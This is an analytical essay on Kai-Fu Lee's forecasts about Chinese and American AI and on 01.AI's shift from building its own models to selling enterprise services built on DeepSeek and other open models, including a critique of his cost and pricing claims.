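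Lee also gives the state a larger role when he recounts the industry's history. He said in the Stanford talk that a government institute in Beijing was the first to buy a thousand chips for generative AI research, when companies were unwilling to pay for them and venture capitalists couldn't afford to. The researchers it supported later spread through the industry. He also told Capgemini that the government's push to put AI into factories creates demand and steers funding.

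None of this shows that officials told companies to release their models openly. Lee's commercial explanation is reasonable, because companies that cannot win with closed models have more to gain from sharing. Whatever the original motive, the government has since made open models part of its foreign policy. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, reports that Xi promoted Chinese open-source models to other countries at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, writes that Beijing uses open source to argue for its vision of global AI governance. Tan adds that Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. Such a restriction would override any company's commercial reasons for sharing them.

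### Which markets will each country win?

Lee expects American companies to lead in selling AI to businesses. He said at a conference in October 2025 that Chinese businesses were not yet used to subscribing to software, according to VentureBeat. He sees this as a serious handicap for China, because American developers can use the revenue from their business customers to build better models.

Lee expects China to lead in consumer applications, and said so again in a 2026 Financial Times interview, republished in Chinese as *金融时报对话李开复* ("The Financial Times talks to Kai-Fu Lee"). At Stanford he had predicted that ByteDance would become the most powerful consumer app company in the world, because it works ferociously hard and is willing to disrupt its own products. He also narrowed his old argument about data, conceding that the United States might have more text for training language models.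 But he said Chinese users were keener to try new apps and worried less about being tracked, so companies could learn more from their behaviour.

Lee compares American AI to the iPhone and Chinese AI to Android. He told Capgemini that Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones, so he thinks they could reach far more people globally while American companies earn most of the profit.

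The evidence for Chinese leadership in consumer AI is mixed. Technology executives and investors told Shen that China was ahead in getting AI applications to everyday users. But China bars foreign AI models, including ChatGPT, so the success of Chinese apps at home does not show that they would win in open competition. Lee told KrASIA that it was "nearly impossible" for Chinese companies to enter the American market, and that building a giant company in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or Latin America would be very hard. He has also expected rapid Chinese adoption too early. In September 2024 he predicted that AI apps would spread much faster in China than in the United States by early 2025, but two months later he said that many Chinese users had still not formed the habit of using AI.

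He also forecast "one country, one model" in the KrASIA interview. An operating system works much the same everywhere, he argued, but a language model has to deal with local laws, values and religion. For example, he said, a model trained mainly on American data might answer questions about Palestinian rights in a way that users elsewhere consider biased. He expected every wealthy country, and every country with many users, to have its own model eventually.

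Four months later he predicted that only three Chinese and four American model makers would survive, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). The two forecasts are consistent only if most national models are adapted from someone else's, which he now recommends. He told Capgemini that countries other than the United States and China should take a leading open model and continue its training on local material. He estimated that this would cost a few million dollars, compared with a few hundred million to train a model from scratch. A country that did this would control its own copy but still depend on a foreign developer, quite possibly a Chinese one, for the next version.

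## Why did Lee turn from building models to building on other companies' open models?

Lee stopped building large models because he concluded that a start-up could not afford to compete with companies that spend billions of dollars on them. Between May 2024 and January 2025, 01.AI stopped building the largest models and moved most of its training staff to Alibaba. 01.AI adopted DeepSeek's open models as the base of its products in March 2025.

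The company had started from nearly the opposite position. When Sinovation Ventures (2023) announced 01.AI's launch, it invited people who believed in AGI to help speed up its arrival. It also listed several opinions it considered mistaken or limited, including that only giant companies could afford large models, that small models were enough, and that foreign open models would suffice to create a Chinese OpenAI. Lee has since adopted the first of these opinions, and 01.AI now earns its money from other developers' open models, although they are Chinese ones.

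### The early case for open models

Lin (2023) reported that by November 2023, 01.AI had finished pre-training Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion weights, and had begun training one with about 100 billion. Lee hoped that developers would use the Yi models to build their own versions of ChatGPT.

Lee explained his reasons at The Economic Club of New York in February 2024. If far more intelligent systems came from closed models, he said, one or two companies would control something brilliant and dangerous, and everyone else would be "beholden" to them. He joked that OpenAI should rename itself "Closed AI". Professors, students, hobbyists and entrepreneurs also cannot learn to train or adjust closed models, and Lee thought the next innovation was more likely to come from these people than from a large company.

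Hyde, the moderator, raised the common objection that an open model might help someone build a biological weapon. Lee replied that closed models could be even more dangerous, because fewer people understand them and the public has to rely on one or two companies to stop abuse. He said that open models let the well-meaning majority work on the defence, and that "Linux is not less secure because it's built by open source".

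The comparison with Linux, an open operating system that runs on many of the world's servers, doesn't address the risk of biological weapons. Openness can make Linux safer because volunteers find flaws and publish repairs, which protect the people who run it. With a biological weapon, the danger comes from the person running the model, who has no reason to install a repair. That person can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. Lee's point about scrutiny has some merit, since outside researchers can study an open model more thoroughly and people also trick closed models into misbehaving. But his reply answers the objection only if openness helps defenders more than attackers, and he gave no reason to expect that in biology.

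Lee told the Economic Club that all of 01.AI's work so far was open, but that the company might later earn money from larger models, paid access or applications. Three months later it released its most capable model, Yi-Large, as a closed one. Yi-Large came seventh on Chatbot Arena, a blind-test ranking, according to the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity. Lee had never promised to publish everything, but the researchers and students he had spoken up for could not study Yi-Large. In New York he had blamed OpenAI's secrecy on greed, while agreeing that secrecy was the best way to make money.

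### Why Lee gave up on bigger models

Lee also concluded from Yi-Large that he was building the wrong kind of model. Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025) reprints an interview he gave the Chinese business publication LatePost that January, in which he said Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap. In May or June 2024, he cancelled a bigger planned successor, Yi-X-Large, and 01.AI worked instead on Yi-Lightning, a "mixture of experts" model. Such a model uses only some of its weights for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run.

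Lee made his full economic argument at a Beijing conference that November. He told KrASIA that training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and that GPT-5 might cost $1 billion, GPT-6 $10 billion and GPT-7 $100 billion. He said that scaling still worked, but that developers now had to spend ten times as much for a modest improvement.

He said this was because the supply of text was growing too slowly and because chips in larger groups were less efficient, spending more of their time passing data to one another. In the LatePost interview he estimated that going from one chip to ten gives the value of 9.5 chips, but that going from 100,000 to a million may give the value of only 300,000. By those estimates, a developer would pay ten times as much for three times the useful computing power. Lee offered the figures as an illustration and cited no measurements.

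His numbers are a reason to think few companies can stay in the race, but not that the race is a bad investment. Scaling laws have always described diminishing returns, with each further gain requiring a multiple of the previous computing power. Whether the gain is worth the price depends on what customers will pay for it, and a somewhat better model may do valuable work that its predecessor could not. Lee had also expected the slowdown while his company was still training larger models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, he said that scaling would "obviously slow down" but was "definitely not at the plateau".

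The stronger part of Lee's argument is about 01.AI's own finances. He told LatePost that 5,000 to 10,000 chips cost $200 million to $300 million a year, and that a start-up could not survive losses of 5, 10 or 20 times its revenue. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, so a chip bill of that size would have been roughly 14 to 21 times its revenue.

Lee still thought very large models were useful as "teachers". A teacher model can label training examples for a smaller model and write new ones, so the smaller model keeps improving after it has learned what it can from ordinary text. He believed that Anthropic was keeping its largest model, Opus, mainly for this purpose because it was too slow and expensive to sell widely. Anthropic has since sold several newer versions of Opus, so he seems to have underestimated the market for large models. But he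 was probably right that 01.AI could not afford to train its own teacher.

### Was Yi-Lightning 500 times cheaper than GPT-4?

01.AI released Yi-Lightning in October 2024, and Lee presented its price as proof that a small company could do well without the largest models. He told KrASIA that GPT-4 had cost $75 per million tokens "just over a year ago", while Yi-Lightning cost 0.99 yuan ($0.14) and performed better. That is a 536-fold difference in price, which he rounded to 500.

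OpenAI charged separately for input, the text a user sends, and output, the text the model writes, so it never had a single price of $75. In the December 2024 interview that Sun published, Lee priced GPT-4o by assuming three input tokens for every output token. The same ratio gives an average price of exactly $75 for the more expensive of the two GPT-4 versions OpenAI sold in 2023, which could handle about 32,000 tokens at once.

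| OpenAI model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Price at three to one | Multiple of Yi-Lightning's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 32,000-token version (2023) | $60 | $120 | $75 | 536 |
| GPT-4, standard version (2023) | $30 | $60 | $37.50 | 268 |
| GPT-4o (late 2024) | $2.50 | $10 | $4.38 | 31 |

Lee also said in that interview that a single call to GPT-4 used to cost $1 to $2. At $75 per million tokens, such a call would use about 13,000 to 27,000 tokens, more than the standard version could hold, so his baseline was almost certainly the expensive version. Yi-Lightning was still about 270 times cheaper than standard GPT-4.

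But DeepSeek was charging almost the same price five months before 01.AI released Yi-Lightning. DeepSeek's V2 model cost 1 yuan per million tokens in May 2024 and started a price war in which Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97 percent, according to a Reuters report carried by DW (2025).

Lee attributed the low price to engineering. 01.AI stored calculations it was likely to need again, so its chips did not have to repeat them, and designed the model from the start around the memory of the machines that would run it. According to the podcast summary of Global Player's *AI in 2025*, the company trained a top model on 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and reduced the cost of inference to 10 cents per million tokens. If that figure applies to Yi-Lightning, 01.AI made about 4 cents per million tokens and would have had to sell 25 trillion tokens to earn $1 million towards salaries and training.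 Lee acknowledged the problem to LatePost, asking of his faster models, "how does this translate into money?"

### What had 01.AI given up before DeepSeek's breakthrough?

Rumours that 01.AI had sold its model-building teams to Alibaba spread in the first week of January 2025. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) cited a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company had laid off its entire pre-training and infrastructure teams in mid-December and Alibaba had then offered them jobs. Lee called the rumours completely false.

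Lee denied the sale but confirmed in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* (2025) that the staff had moved. 01.AI told its pre-training and infrastructure teams about the change in mid-December, and by the end of the month the pre-training staff had offers from Tongyi, the Alibaba division that develops the Qwen models. The infrastructure team went to Alibaba's cloud business. Lee told LatePost that most of these employees would join a joint laboratory and work for Alibaba, while 01.AI kept a small team for each task. 01.AI would continue pre-training, but build nothing larger than Yi-Lightning.

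It is unclear whether Alibaba paid for the staff. People close to the deal said the companies had agreed on a price for a team of about 60, according to Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*. Lee told LatePost that Alibaba was not acquiring 01.AI's assets, but would not discuss the terms further. He also denied selling chips to Alibaba, saying that 01.AI rented all its computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Rai's report that the company had stockpiled Nvidia chips, unless another firm held them on its behalf.

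DeepSeek's breakthrough cannot explain why Lee gave up on the largest models. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025. By then Lee had cancelled Yi-X-Large and 01.AI had told its teams they were moving. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, writes that Lee "conceded the model race after DeepSeek", which is true only of the smaller models 01.AI had still meant to train.

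Lee's public statements lagged behind his decisions. He told LatePost that he had seen the need for the new direction by the third quarter of 2024 and then discussed it with Alibaba. Yet in late November he was still defending what he called a "three-in-one" strategy, in which one company builds the infrastructure, the models and the applications. He compared it to how Apple made the iPhone. About two weeks later, 01.AI told most of the people responsible for two of the three parts that they were leaving.

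### Why he adopted DeepSeek

In the December 2024 interview with Sun's publication, Lee advised businesses against adapting open models themselves. He said that the best closed models performed better, that many open models were slow and expensive to run, and that even large companies lacked the experts to retrain them. He was willing to bet that a model company would do the job better in almost 95 percent of cases. He also gave a "100% guarantee" that customers who adapted 01.AI's own open model themselves would get a worse result than if they paid 01.AI for a closed one.

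In March 2025 Lee told Bloomberg that it had become clear "that open-source will be the winner", according to 01.AI's transcript. That week his company launched a platform for using DeepSeek's models in business. He said chief executives had come back from the Chinese New Year holiday wanting DeepSeek in their companies, but found that it did not connect to their databases or software. 01.AI would supply the layers around DeepSeek, which Lee compared to the kernel of Windows, the core of the operating system, because most people have little use for a kernel alone.

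Lee had changed his mind about which model a company should use, but he still thought it should pay a specialist to set the model up. The change also followed a rule he had given LatePost in January, that no company should cling to pre-training once its results were no better than the open models. He had added that 01.AI would be pragmatic if an open model ever replaced Yi-Lightning, and one did within about ten weeks. DeepSeek thus explains why 01.AI stopped relying on its own models and why it did so that quickly. In both months, however, Lee recommended the service his company was selling.

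Lee still favoured openness, but his reasons had changed. In 2024 he had talked mainly about access for researchers and the concentration of power. In a November 2025 interview transcribed by mvark, he emphasised that open models are free, so 01.AI never has to pay DeepSeek or Alibaba, and that customers can keep secret data on their own machines. He said that 01.AI would use whichever open model was best. When the interviewer asked who would pay for the innovation, Lee said that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu would subsidise it because AI was fundamental to their main businesses. 01.AI therefore depends on larger companies continuing to give their models away.

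Lee also argued in March 2025 that OpenAI might not be sustainable. He said it had spent $7 billion on operations in 2024, while DeepSeek "probably" spent 2 percent of that, or about $140 million. He gave no source for the percentage, and the comparison is a poor measure of efficiency because OpenAI was serving hundreds of millions of people and paying for a much larger research programme. Lee himself said DeepSeek had made computing five to ten times cheaper. The same work would then cost 10 to 20 percent of what OpenAI spent, so most of the gap between that and 2 percent must come from DeepSeek doing less.

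### What does 01.AI do now?

In June 2026 Lee described the change to Song as a calculation of how much money 01.AI would need to come first and how likely it was to succeed. The following month, in 企业家杂志's magazine interview *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026), he said more bluntly that foreign competitors had been using so much money and computing power that 01.AI had no chance of winning, so he gave up on AGI. He said the past year had been one of the three darkest periods of his life, with a third of the office's desks empty at one point. In January 2025, by contrast, he had told LatePost that his dream of building the Microsoft of the AGI era was not over.

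Lee now models 01.AI on Palantir, an American company whose software combines an organisation's data and helps its leaders make decisions. He compares a language model to a brilliant new graduate who knows nothing about their employer. To be useful, the model needs what Palantir calls an ontology, a structured description of the business that includes who reports to whom, which data matter and who makes each decision. 01.AI builds the ontology, adds agents and sells the result to chief executives as a complete overhaul of their companies.

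Lee told Song that he had met more than a hundred chief executives in a year and that 10 to 15 percent of such approaches led to a sale. He prefers contracts worth tens of millions of yuan to the small customer-service projects that many AI companies compete for. His customers include the city governments of Wuhan and Neijiang, and 01.AI and the agricultural conglomerate CP Group have a joint venture that uses AI on chicken farms. He also advises Kazakhstan's government as part of a plan to help countries build AI systems they control themselves.

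The business appears to be growing quickly. Song reports orders of about 500 million yuan ($70 million) in 2025 and 1.5 billion yuan ($210 million) in 2026. But the introduction to the interview describes the 2026 figure as contracts already counted, while one of Song's questions calls it a target. Orders differ from revenue, which a company records as it does the work, and neither figure shows whether 01.AI makes a profit. The company plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027, which would require it to publish its accounts.

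In September 2026 01.AI closed its public service for trying and renting models. The next month it announced hundreds of millions of yuan in funding from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, where it will move its headquarters, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). Weeks later, in the Fortune interview, Lee likened the funding of Chinese AI companies to that of American ones. TechNode also reports that about half of 01.AI's revenue comes from abroad. That would make the company vulnerable if China restricted foreign access to its best models, as regulators were reportedly discussing.

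### Did his forecasts for other developers come true?

In March 2025, Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive in China, and xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States. He thought a fourth Chinese company might survive, and expected dozens of others to keep trying. He had also predicted a shakeout in 2023, when he told Osawa and Yang that Chinese developers were in a "qualifying round".

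The Chinese half of the forecast looks too narrow so far. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, although Lee had said the previous November that start-ups building their own foundation models faced an "uphill struggle". TechNode reports that Lee's own company, 01.AI, now adapts GLM for its customers as well as DeepSeek and Qwen, and GLM comes from Zhipu, a start-up that was not on his list. Lee set no deadline, however, so the shakeout could still come. On the American side, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the strongest public models, as he expected. xAI, which he had named as one of the two fastest-moving developers, has not caught up with them.

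He was partly right about OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Costs that quarter were therefore about three times what Lee had said OpenAI spent in all of 2024. But revenue had almost tripled in a year, so free competitors had not taken away its customers. Growth now shows signs of slowing. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) puts annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months.

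Lee had already softened his view in the November 2025 interview, where he said that most of OpenAI's spending was an investment in future revenue. He thought that if sales grew two to five times over the next three years, they would justify the company's valuation "at some point". In his Chinese account of the interview, he explained that by a bubble he meant share values running ahead of revenue, and that he did not doubt the technology. Eight months earlier he had asked whether OpenAI's strategy was sustainable. He now called it a big bet with a big possible return, though he still preferred the Chinese companies' cheaper approach.

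Anthropic's success is harder to reconcile with Lee's claim that open source would win. The company keeps its models closed, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Open models may still win more users, especially in poorer countries, but closed ones have not lost the customers who pay most. Lee partly explained this in his July 2026 magazine interview. He said 01.AI had worked on AI for programming but had made the mistake of not staking everything on it. He thought the other Chinese start-ups and perhaps OpenAI had made the same mistake, and said only Anthropic had seized the opportunity.
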